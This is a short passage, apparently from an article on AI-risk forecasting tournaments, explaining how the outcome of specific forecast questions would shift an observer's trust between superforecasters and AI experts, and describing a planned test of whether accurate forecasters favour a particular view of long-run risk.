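The first row shows that one outcome of such a test can shift an observer's view much more than the other. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, the observer who started at even odds should move to 90 per cent for the experts. If he doesn't, the observer should move only to 48 per cent, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

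The second row matters most for the experts' estimates, since their median for rapid progress is five times their median for slow progress. It would matter less to a sceptic who thinks people will control AI however capable it becomes. That sceptic is waiting for evidence of serious harm, and could see superhuman AI arrive by 2030 without changing their mind about the danger.

The institute also plans to check again whether more accurate forecasters tend to hold a particular view of long-run risk, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. If the most accurate forecasters cluster at the high or low end, that would be the first evidence from a track record about which side to trust. If the correlation is again close to zero, a good forecasting record will still be little help in deciding between an estimate of 0.1 per cent and one of 20 per cent.
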